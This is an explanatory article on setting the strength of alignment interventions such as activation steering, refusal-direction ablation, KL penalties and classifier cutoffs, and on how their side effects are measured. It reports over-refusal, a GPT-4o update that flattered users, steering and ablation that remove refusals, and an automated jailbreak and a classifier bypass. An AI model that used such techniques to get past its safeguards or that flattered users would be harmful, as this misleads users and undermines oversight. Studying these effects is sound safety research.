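# Setting the strength of alignment interventions when side effects are poorly known

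## The five kinds of setting and why their costs are hard to know

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers change how it behaves. They might make it more polite, or less willing to help with a crime. Many of their methods have a strength parameter, a number that sets how strongly the method acts on the model or its outputs. The value chosen for this number is the operating point. Developers usually measure the target effect, which is the change in behaviour they wanted. The method also causes unwanted changes, which are off-target costs even if nobody measures them. Choosing the operating point when many of these costs are unknown is a practical problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

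*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) works through a typical case, in which a developer's chat model refuses too many harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal. The remedy pushes the model's internal state towards compliance while it writes, and a coefficient sets the size of the push. The researchers tried coefficients from 0 to 2 on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and chose about 1.3, where a plot showed that it answered ordinary questions as well as the unmodified model. They then used 1.3 on two other models. On one of these, Gemma-7B, refusals of harmless test prompts fell from 18% to 1%. But on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of 400 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 2% to 38.5%. A developer who looked only at harmless refusals and answer quality would have seen both improve. The plot did include refusals of harmful questions, but the selection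 rule counted a low refusal rate as success, so it treated the loss of those refusals as a benefit.

### Five numbers

The number 1.3 is a steering coefficient. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and at each layer of its network it holds a long list of numbers for each token, its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from one running list and adds its own results to it. This list is the residual stream, and the usual source for the idea is Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe the common way to find a direction in these activations, with safe behaviour on code as the example. Run a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones through the model, average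 the activations at one layer over each set, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

With two numbers in place of thousands, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 2) give v = (2, −1). This difference of means is the steering vector. When the model answers a new prompt, the developer adds a multiple of it to the residual stream h:

h ← h + αv

Setting α to 0 leaves the activations unchanged, and a negative α pushes them in the opposite direction. A larger α moves them further from their original values. The intended behaviour does not appear if α is too small, and the model's performance collapses if it is too large.

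Directional ablation removes the same kind of direction from a model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied it to a direction for refusal at every layer and every token. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the operation as x ← x − (x·r)r, where r is the direction scaled to length one. The product x·r measures how much of the activation x lies along r, so the subtraction leaves none of it. Multiplying the subtracted term by a fraction λ, the ablation magnitude, removes only that share, so λ = 0.5 leaves half. Because λ = 1 removes all of it, the ablation magnitude has a natural stopping point that a steering coefficient lacks.

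The KL penalty acts during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. The score is only a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, the quality that people care about, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes even a nearly perfectly trained reward model as at best correlated with how well the chatbot serves its users. Past some point, training that raises the score makes the answers worse. Developers therefore subtract a charge for drifting away from a reference model, most often the model as it stood before this stage of training:

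reward = proxy reward − β · D(P‖Q)

Here P is the model in training, Q is the reference model, and D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose a model can only refuse a request or answer it. The reference model refuses 10% of the time and the trained model 30%. The divergence is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.15 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the reference model refused only 1% of the time, the divergence would be 0.78 nats. The penalty is largest when the trained model often does what the reference model almost never did. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat, so a larger β means less change to the model. Anyone who switches between this method and steering has to remember that a larger steering coefficient means more change.

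Refusal thresholds and classifier cutoffs both turn a score into a yes or a no. A refusal threshold is the level of apparent harm at which the model itself declines, so lowering it produces more refusals. Often nobody sets this level directly, and it results from the training data, the guidelines behind that data, and the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of each conversation. Lambert gives an example of a badly placed threshold from early chat models, in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process, which only means stopping a program, and the model declines to explain how to harm processes "or any other living being".

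A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse, and its cutoff is the score above which it intervenes. A lower cutoff blocks more. When Anthropic, an AI company, released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent most biology requests, and the cybersecurity requests they flagged, to a less capable model. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. If a classifier flags 50 of 1,000 harmless requests and 9 of 10 harmful ones, its false positive rate is 5% and its false negative rate is 10%. Moving the cutoff lowers one rate but raises the other, so lowering both requires a better classifier. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but this is not a false positive rate because it counts all kinds of sessions and includes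 correct blocks.

### Benefit minus cost

All five choices have the same form. Write s for the strength parameter, B(s) for the benefit and C(s) for the off-target cost. The best operating point is the s that maximises

B(s) − C(s), where C(s) = C_measured(s) + C_unmeasured(s).

Whether a higher number means a stronger or a weaker intervention, a developer can only maximise the benefit minus the measured harm. Suppose an intervention of strength s has a benefit of 4s and a measured harm of s². The best choice appears to be s = 2, with a net gain of 4. If there is also an unmeasured harm of s², the true optimum is s = 1, with a net gain of 2. A developer who chooses s = 2 gets a net gain of zero but believes it is 4.

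The choice of s depends on how fast the unmeasured cost changes with strength, not on how large it is. A cost that is the same at every setting, such as the delay from running a classifier at all, may be a reason to drop the method but not to use a lower setting.

Not knowing the side effects isn't always a reason to choose a weaker setting. For a steering coefficient it usually is, because people have already tested the model at zero, and the unknowns grow as the coefficient moves away from it. For a classifier, the worst unknown harms may come from a lenient setting. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives, because misuse could be catastrophic. Two months later it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about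 85% in the company's own tests. Any rule for choosing a setting when harms are unmeasured has to start from which settings probably cause them. It also has to put benefits and harms in a common unit, and there is no obvious way to weigh a student's blocked homework question against help with a weapon.

### Why part of the cost stays unmeasured

The most obvious reason is a shortage of tests. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared the existing benchmarks for steering and found that each measures only a small part of the possible damage. AxBench checks only whether steered answers still follow the instruction and read fluently. FaithSteer-BENCH tests each method at a single strength and leaves out side effects on language quality and safety. They ran their own suite of 15 metrics on 23 methods and found that side effects generally grew with the target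 effect as strength increased. But to limit compute, they ran the more demanding benchmarks, including the one for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), on only 50 of the 500 concepts they steered towards.

Prediction cannot yet make up for how little is known about side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict them, but reports that researchers mostly measure side effects after steering and disagree about whether a vector's overlap with safety-related directions predicts them. Two steering vectors can still interfere with each other when they are at right angles and so have no overlap.

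A company can launch a model with a bad side effect because no test measures it. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The settings involved were the relative weights of several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the standard evaluations looked good and that users in a small trial liked the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, so the testers had no score to weigh against the good results. OpenAI gave their warning too little weight and launched the update, then began to withdraw it within days.

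Some side effects, such as lost trust, do not show up in any evaluation of the model, including a benchmark of blocked requests. For example, Fable 5 came with limits on helping to develop advanced language models, and users could not see when these applied. Anthropic made the limits visible after complaints, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff".

Tests can also miss a behaviour simply because it is rare. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000, but will occur about 100 times in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses this problem. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, measures how the highest probabilities rise from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, and extends that trend to the one query in 100,000 that no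 test of ordinary size would contain. The forecasts can be sensitive to the set of queries they start from.

Users and their inputs also change. Yang and colleagues tested steering on English prompts and then on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The target effect often persisted in the new language, but the side effects tended to get worse, as answers became less fluent and strayed further from the question. A developer who rechecks only the target effect will miss this. Side effects can also get worse as use changes over time. OpenAI noted that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and flattery does more damage in such advice than in a reply to a request for a recipe.

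Settings can also interfere with one another. Xiong and colleagues built a second steering vector only to make models answer in JSON, a data format, but it raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled from 0% to 11.5%. They offer a simplified picture of how this could happen. Suppose the model refuses when a score, w·h, exceeds a threshold, where h is the model's activations and w is a harmfulness direction. Steering replaces h with h + αv, which shifts the score by α(w·v). If v points even slightly against w, a large enough α pushes the scores of harmful requests below the threshold. Raising the steering coefficient then has the same effect as loosening the refusal threshold. OpenAI describes a similar interaction in GPT-4o. Each change looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

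Finally, a benchmark can understate the risk from adversaries, because it averages over prompts written in advance, whereas an attacker searches for prompts that work. Xiong and colleagues ran an automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies. It succeeded 77% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and 95% of the time against the version steered towards compliance. Attacks can also lead developers to adopt safeguards that produce more false positives. Before Fable 5's release, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Within three days of the release, the US government had learned of a narrower bypass, found by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave access only to capabilities that weaker models also have. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks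 the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

### Ad hoc and principled choices

A choice of strength is ad hoc if it rests on convention, a judgment by eye or an earlier paper's setting, and principled if it follows from a stated objective, measured side effects and a bound on the error in those measurements. Most choices in practice fall between the two.

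*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), a study of occupational bias, chooses its coefficients in a nearly ad hoc way, from a plot of reading level and perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is, which tends to rise when the text turns to gibberish) at seven strengths on 25 questions. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses a repeatable rule. It starts at a strength of 15, lowers it by one until the model stops repeating itself, and averages the resulting strengths over a set of validation examples. Repetition is the only side effect the rule measures, and because of the averaging, some examples get a higher strength than the one at which their own repetition stopped.

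*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), on steering against sycophancy, sets its coefficients far more carefully. The procedure tunes each coefficient on one half of the questions, compares its effect with that of ten random vectors, and fixes the value before testing. It searches coefficients up to 5,000 for one model and 500 for another, because the models' activations differ in size and the same coefficient would steer one more strongly than the other. But these steps all concern the benefit of steering. The procedure marks settings at which the model breaks down, but doesn't use those marks to choose the coefficient.

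Yang and colleagues come closer to a principled choice in some of their comparisons, where they fix one strength per method by maximising a single score. The score combines the target effect with relevance and fluency, and falls to zero if any of the three does. This objective is explicit and accounts for two measured side effects. However, they choose the strength on the same prompts they use for evaluation, and acknowledge that this may make it look better than it is. None of these procedures includes an error bound, such as 95% confidence that the chosen setting raises compliance with harmful requests by no more than one percentage point. Such a bound would still cover only the side effects that someone had thought to measure.

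## Measuring dose: what a strength number means

Even a careful error bound on a setting such as α = 2 would hold only for the model, layer and steering vector it was measured on. The size of the push, αv, depends on the length of v as well as on α. For example, with α = 2, a raw difference of means of length 8 gives a push of length 16, but the same vector scaled to length one gives a push of length 2. Activations also differ in size between layers and models, so a push of the same length can be strong in one place and weak in another.

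Other strength parameters have the same problem. Multiplying every reward by ten while leaving β at 0.1 has the same effect as cutting β to 0.01, and a classifier cutoff of 0.8 means little without knowing what share of requests it flags. Developers need a dose, which is a strength measured on a scale that allows comparison across layers, models or methods. For steering, the two main candidates are the size of the push relative to the activations and how far the model's outputs move.

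### Strength relative to the activations

Doctors often prescribe in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, does something similar for steering, dividing the length of the push by the typical length of the activations at that layer:

η = |α|m/r

Here r is the average length of the unmodified activations, and m is the length of the steering vector. Raj first rescales all the vectors at a layer to their average length, so they share one m. Suppose m is 8 and α is 2. In an early layer where r is 40, η is 0.4. In a later layer where r is 160, the same α gives an η of 0.1, and restoring the original dose would take α = 8.

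This scale is easy to compute, since it needs only the lengths of some vectors, and it predicts some of the damage. Across 56 steering settings on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 between η and how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text. A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly. The correlation with lost accuracy on school maths problems was weaker, at 0.57.

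η depends only on the length of the push, but the effect also depends on its direction. Raj's steering vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random vectors at the same η hardly changed the target behaviour. Side effects also vary with the depth at which the push is applied. Raj steered towards one behaviour at a time, holding η at 0.20, and measured the effect on six others. The average shift in the other behaviours was 3.6 percentage points when the push was about 42% of the way through the network, and 0.6 to 1.6 at the other six depths. η also doesn't depend on how many layers or tokens receive the push, so a method that steers at every layer can have the same η as one that steers at a single layer.

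### How far the outputs move

The alternative is to measure the disturbance where it comes out. Run the model on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour, with and without steering, and average the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions:

κ = average of D(p₀‖p_c)

Here p₀ is the original model's next-token distribution, and p_c is its distribution after steering adds c times the vector v. The coefficient c corresponds to α. The original model comes first in this formula and second in the KL penalty, but the order makes little difference for small changes.

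Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, use this off-target KL to compare steering vectors, and give a rule for small pushes:

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

When c is small, doubling it roughly quadruples κ. Because κ is a KL divergence, it can't be negative, and it is zero without steering. The curve of κ against c therefore has its minimum at c = 0, where its slope is zero. Near that minimum, a smooth curve is approximately a parabola, so κ grows roughly with the square of c.

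The parabola's steepness depends on F, the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the outputs are to movement in each direction. As the activations move along v, the log-probability of each possible next token changes at some rate. The quantity vᵀFv is the average of the squares of these rates, with each token weighted by the probability the model gives it.

Pushes of the same length can have very different effects depending on their direction. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, each with a probability of one half. Moving the activations one unit along direction A changes the log-odds between the tokens by 2, while one unit along direction B changes them by 0.1. For two tokens, vᵀFv is p(1 − p) times the square of this change per unit, which gives 0.25 × 4 = 1 for A and 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 for B. At c = 0.4, κ is about 0.08 nats for A and 0.0002 for B, a ratio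 of 400. To reach 0.08 nats along B, c would have to be 8.

The same example shows that the rule fails when c is large. Doubling c to 0.8 along A should raise κ to 0.32 nats, and the exact figure is 0.29. At c = 4 the rule gives 8 nats but the exact figure is 3.3, because the model already puts almost all its probability on one token, so raising c further changes its output little.

Real models have much larger differences between directions. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed the Fisher information at four layers of GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model. This measure combines how the later layers carry a push forward to the final layer with how sensitive the token probabilities are to a change there. The most sensitive direction was typically 50 to 95 million times as sensitive as the least. By an entropy-based count, the sensitivity at layer 3 was spread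 over only about 18 of 768 directions. Two vectors with the same η can therefore disturb the model by very different amounts.

Anyone who uses κ should measure it at the strength they intend to use instead of extrapolating from a weaker one. Wang and colleagues prove that the quadratic rule is accurate for pushes below a certain length, but typical pushes in their synthetic test models were 82 to 1,183 times longer than that. The value of κ also depends on the prompts and the number of tokens used to measure it. Raj measures it on the next token after each of 48 prompts about other behaviours, while SteerCheck measures it over 16 tokens on neutral prompts, so 0.1 nats in one study is not the same dose as 0.1 nats in the other.

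### Comparing steering vectors at equal KL

Researchers often support a steering vector by showing that it changes behaviour more than random vectors of the same length. The comparison may be unfair, since the steering vector could win simply by disturbing the outputs more. Matching κ removes this advantage. Solving the small-push rule for c and multiplying by vᵀ∇s, the rate at which a behaviour score s rises along v, gives

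change in s ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, two vectors can differ only in how much they change behaviour for a given disturbance. The square root also means that quadrupling the disturbance only doubles the effect, at least while the pushes are small.

Luo and colleagues applied this test to a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B correct a mistaken user instead of agreeing. For every vector, they searched for a coefficient that brought κ to between 0.09 and 0.11 nats, using only neutral prompts and not the behaviour they were going to score. The score was the difference between the logits for the two possible answers, where logits are the numbers the model converts into probabilities. Across 128 test items, the steering vector raised this score by 4.23 on average, and the same vector with its sign reversed lowered it by 3.90.

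They then ran three kinds of control, with 320 vectors in each. The first used random directions, and the second used random mixtures of the eight directions in which the activations vary most. For the third and strictest, they rebuilt the steering vector from its own pairs of example answers, but chose at random which answer in each pair counted as the desired one. The cosine in the table is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

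| Control | Effect at the 95th percentile | Vectors that matched or beat the steering vector | Share with a cosine of 0.5 or more to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Mixtures of the main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Coin-flipped example pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, which is 26.5% of the effect that a paper would normally credit to the steering vector. If the small-push rule were exact, this average would be close to zero, because a random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. Part of the change therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in any direction. Vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the original steering vector still had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91%.

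The steering vector clearly beat the random directions and the mixtures on average effect. Against the coin-flipped vectors, its adjusted p-value was 0.016, which narrowly missed the researchers' preset requirement of less than 0.01. This is weaker evidence against the vector than it sounds, because coin flips often leave the direction largely intact, and all four of the vectors that beat the original had a cosine above 0.8 to it. The steering vector also failed a second requirement, on the items it helped least, because the seventh-worst of the 128 moved by 1.5 in the wrong direction. Nobody knows how easily a good vector could fail that requirement by chance, but vectors that made Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite continue a text in French passed the whole test.

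Luo and colleagues also tested what such vectors do. They gave the same two models 64 facts, each once with a user who had it wrong and once with a user who had it right. They scored each model's preferences in two ways, for four comparisons in total. Steering raised the score for correcting the mistaken user in all four, but in three it also lowered the score when the user was right. That looks more like a tendency to contradict people than a preference for the truth. But in the models' written answers, as judged by three human raters, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, with no loss when the user was right, while Qwen3-14B barely changed.

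The 26.5% comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, so it is not a standard discount for every steering result. Raj also ran random vectors at matched off-target KL, over seven behaviours and four models, and their average effect was between 0 and 1.4 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the steering vectors. Luo and colleagues are wary of calling κ a dose. In their fits, κ grew with the square of the coefficient, but the behavioural effect per unit of √κ changed with strength. Matching κ allows a fair comparison at one level of disturbance but does not predict the effect at another.

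### Choosing directions that disturb less

If some directions disturb the outputs far more than others, it should be possible to get the same target effect at a lower κ by steering along a different one. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, show how to do this at the final layer, where the model turns activations into token probabilities. Suppose q is a probe, a direction along which one can read off how strongly a concept is present. Ordinary steering adds q itself. Their method, dual steering, takes a series of small steps Δh, each of which solves

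F Δh = εq

where ε is a small number and F is recomputed after every step. Roughly, this favours movement that raises the probe's reading without changing the output probabilities much. They prove that any least-KL way of reaching a given probe reading lies on the dual path. If the concept also separates cleanly from everything else the model might write, the same point minimises the change to unrelated outputs. In one example they steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs. Ordinary steering leaked probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains".

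Developers rarely steer at the final layer, however. Wang and colleagues extended the idea to earlier layers by correcting for sensitivity, and tested it on three verb endings. For the same change in the verb, five existing methods typically caused 1.4 to 6.5 times as much off-target KL as the corrected method in GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as much in the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters. In the deepest layers they tried in the larger models, the correction no longer gave a significant advantage. Verb endings are also a convenient case because the target words are easy to separate from the rest of the vocabulary, which is much harder to do for honesty or refusal.

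Computing F for a large model is expensive. COAST, a method from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, uses a cheaper substitute. It scores a move from activation h to activation x as

damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text. Directions along which the activations are usually large get a high weight, so movement along them counts as more disruptive. COAST then searches for the x with the least damage, among those that have the same length as h and the required alignment with the steering direction. For speed it takes only one step of this search.

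The researchers steered four models into complying with harmful requests and checked their accuracy on six small benchmarks. At equal rates of compliance, COAST kept up to 20% more accuracy than simply adding the steering vector. A plain rotation, Slerp, which also preserves the length of the activations but treats all directions alike, did almost as well, so most of this gain probably doesn't come from the weighting. Averaged over strengths, COAST and Slerp differed by at most 0.33 percentage points in accuracy and 2.1 in compliance on any model.

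Nguyen and colleagues also report that their damage score tracks lost accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. But they obtained those points by varying the steering strength, and any measure that grows with strength would correlate with the loss. A better test would compare pushes of equal length in different directions. Σ may also be a poor guide to safety, because it reflects where activations usually lie, not how the outputs respond. A direction that is rarely active in ordinary text gets a low weight even if it controls something important.

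### Rare behaviours in a small average

Off-target KL measures the outputs, but averaging can hide a large change in behavior on rare prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and steering cuts the chance of a refusal from 99% to 1%. The KL divergence on that prompt's refuse-or-comply choice is about 4.5 nats, but it adds only 0.00045 nats to the average, less than half a percent of the budget SteerCheck used. If the neutral prompts include no such request, it adds nothing. In an exploratory run, Luo and colleagues found a setting with a neutral KL of 0.000000078 nats and an effect of about 71 on one of their other measures.

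Even when the KL is low, the model's preferences among unrelated outputs can change. Park and colleagues found such cases, in which the ranking of those outputs shifted considerably. KL also does not depend on what words mean. Moving a given amount of probability from "large" to "big" changes it by the same amount as moving it from "unsafe" to "safe", if the starting probabilities are the same. Whatever scale they use, developers who care about refusals still need to count them on harmful requests.

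## How steering effects and side effects change with strength

To choose the coefficient, a developer needs dose-response curves, which plot the target effect and each side effect against strength. A count of refusals at one coefficient gives only one point on one curve. Most of these curves bend, and some reverse direction, so two measurements are usually not enough to draw one.

### A model simple enough to solve

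Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain much of this with a language model simple enough for them to work out exactly how it responds to steering. Its vocabulary is split into separate groups of words, one for each concept. Every prompt contains words from a single concept, and each word is more likely to follow a prompt from its own concept than a prompt from any other. Each prompt has its own list of activations, which training can set freely, and one matrix turns these directly into logits. Training is perfect, so the model's probabilities match those in its data. The researchers acknowledge that real prompts mix concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words.

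In this model, adding α times a difference-of-means vector changes the probability of each word z in a simple way:

p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) · exp(αM(z))

p₀ is the original probability, and ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so the probabilities add up to one. M(z), the word's log-odds, is its average log-probability after prompts that show the concept minus its average log-probability after prompts that don't. M is positive for words of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

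The rescaling is what makes the curves bend. A word gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the words the model is likely to write. Steering keeps raising that average, which eventually overtakes every word except those with the highest M. Suppose a developer steers towards joy, and the model has four ways to complete "Today I feel":

| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
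|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecstatic | 2 | 1% | 3% | 31% | 85% |
| happy | 1 | 9% | 16% | 38% | 14% |
| busy | 0 | 50% | 54% | 28% | 1% |
| gloomy | −1 | 40% | 26% | 3% | 0% |

"Busy" is unrelated to joy, but its probability rises at first because that of "gloomy" falls so quickly. "Busy" peaks near α = 0.6, "happy" peaks near 2, and "ecstatic" keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their model, most words' probabilities rise, peak and then fall, and every off-target word peaks at a lower α than any target word. There can therefore be a range of strengths where off-target words are becoming less likely, target words are becoming more likely, and the output has not yet collapsed onto a few words.

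That range depends on the prompt. Suppose the model is completing "The office was", where "ecstatic" and "happy" start at a tenth of their earlier probabilities and "busy" starts at 59%. The probability of "happy" now peaks at an α of about 3.2 instead of about 2. At α = 2, the two joyful words have 69% of the probability after "Today I feel" but only 16% after "The office was". Raising α to 3.2 increases their share after "The office was" to 58%, but leaves "busy" with only 6% after "Today I feel". Any single coefficient is therefore a compromise between prompts, and the developer's choice depends on which prompts they tested. The researchers suggest adapting α to each prompt, but leave a principled rule for this to future work.

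Adding up the probabilities of a concept's words hides most of this movement. The total for the target concept keeps rising with α, along an S-shaped curve. The total for a concept whose words all have the lowest M falls steadily, and the total for one with no extreme words falls towards zero whichever way the developer steers. A concept score can be close to its maximum when the output is nearly useless. In the example, the two joyful words together reach 99% at α = 4, where the model writes "ecstatic" almost every time.

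The third result concerns cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. For small α,

rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½α²V

where V is the variance of M over the words the model would otherwise write, averaged over prompts. This is the same parabola as the small-push rule for off-target KL. In a perfectly trained model the two costs are equal, if one measures both on the training text.

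Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This is true almost by definition in their setup, because a model that already predicts as well as possible can only get worse. Their result doesn't imply that every benchmark score must fall.

### Tests on eleven language models

Real transformers also normalise their activations, rescaling them to a standard size before using them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the output of such a model converges to a distribution that depends on the steering vector but not on the prompt. Cross-entropy then stops rising, so a side-effect curve that levels off at high strength can mean that the model has stopped responding to the prompt.

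They tested these predictions on eleven models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and lying. The probabilities of individual tokens rose, peaked and fell as the theory predicts, even when they steered only the last token of the prompt or built the steering vector from ten examples on each side. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength in all the models, and levelled off at large strengths.

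The prediction of an S-shaped curve for whole concepts held less reliably, and the researchers call it "partially verified". The curves were messier for lying than for joy, and the fit was worst for steering at early layers. At some strengths the most likely next token was a punctuation mark, so the concept temporarily faded from the text.

Some of the mismatch came from the scoring. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that rose, dipped and rose again, because the model acting as judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of the early rise. The original instructions also let the judge count any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. This biases the scores towards a curve that never falls, since gibberish full of cruel words still counts as evil.

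### Sweeps of strength in practice

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early sweep on a commercial model, tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet. These features are directions in the model's activations that an automated method had picked out and labelled. The researchers steered with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20, a range they call "arbitrary". Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that all 29 features shared this "sweet spot". Its edges are approximate because the sweep used few strengths and the accuracy estimates, based on ten sampled answers per question, were noisy.

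Side effects appeared well inside the sweet spot. Increasing the steering strength of a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration changed it by only 3.9%. Measuring MMLU accuracy would not have revealed either effect.

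Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested far more kinds of behaviour. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, from double spacing to deception to imitating Marie Curie, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. The trait score typically peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily from the start. Across all trials, relevance averaged 44 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 80 when they described the persona in the prompt instead.

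A minority of targets, mostly format and style, kept improving at higher coefficients. This may be because a text can keep features such as double spacing even after it stops making sense.

The best coefficient also depended on how much data went into the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples could be used at higher ones. A developer who rebuilds a vector from more data should therefore measure the curve again. Bas and Novak could not predict steering success from the distance between the positive and negative examples (the correlation was −0.045). These results come from one layer of one model, and the two analyses differ on which categories of behaviour are easiest to steer.

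### Separating preference from utility

The score of a written answer mixes two things, namely whether the model leans towards the trait and whether it can still write a proper answer. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure them separately. For each question they prepare two matched answers, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities p₊ and p₋, then

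preference = ln(p₊/p₋)

utility = ln((p₊ + p₋)/(1 − p₊ − p₋))

Suppose a user asks for a restaurant review, and the model gives a favourable review a probability of 6% and a critical one 2%. Steering towards positive sentiment cuts these to 3% and 0.1%. Preference rises from 1.1 to 3.4, because the favourable review goes from three times as likely as the critical one to 30 times as likely, but utility falls from −2.4 to −3.4. Anyone who counted only favourable reviews would find half as many as before and might conclude that the vector pointed the wrong way.

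Xu and colleagues applied this to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As they increased the strength, preference rose almost linearly, then bent and levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength, fell in both directions and eventually settled at a lower level. They found similar curves when they scaled up small trained changes to the model's weights instead of a steering vector.

The proposed explanation is that ordinary text produces activations in a limited region, and the later layers of the network only work properly on activations in or near that region. Weak steering shifts the activations within the region, while strong steering moves them out of it. A formula based on this idea fits the curves closely, usually explaining over 95% of the variation. But it has up to nine adjustable parameters for each preference curve, so it would fit many smooth curves even if the explanation were wrong.

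The definition of utility is also narrow, since a good third review counts against the model. Xu and colleagues mostly studied attributes such as sentiment and style, and say that safety-critical content remains largely unexplored.

Even so, the log-odds scale is useful for reading other people's curves, because the same shift in log-odds can be a large or small change in percentage points depending on how common the behaviour was at the start. Adding 1 to the log-odds can take a behaviour from 38% to 62%, but only from 1.8% to 4.7%. Two models can therefore respond equally to a vector in log-odds and still have very different curves when the vertical axis shows percentages.

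### Four shapes of curve

As steering strength increases within the tested range, the target effect may level off, peak and then fall, move opposite to the intended direction, or stay flat. Each pattern has more than one possible cause, and the right response depends on the cause.

**Saturating curves** rise and then level off. The behaviour may be as strong as it can get, in which case a stronger intervention only adds side effects. The metric may also have reached its maximum, since a percentage cannot go above 100 even if the log-odds keep rising. Or the judge may be giving full marks to broken text. The quickest way to tell is to read some of the answers from the plateau.

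**Peaked curves** rise and then fall. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered language models' summaries of news articles at strengths up to 5. The summaries kept closer to the chosen topic up to a strength of 2, but at 5 the text broke down and the topic score fell. In such a case, the fall reflects a loss of utility and is weak evidence of whether the model is still biased towards the target.

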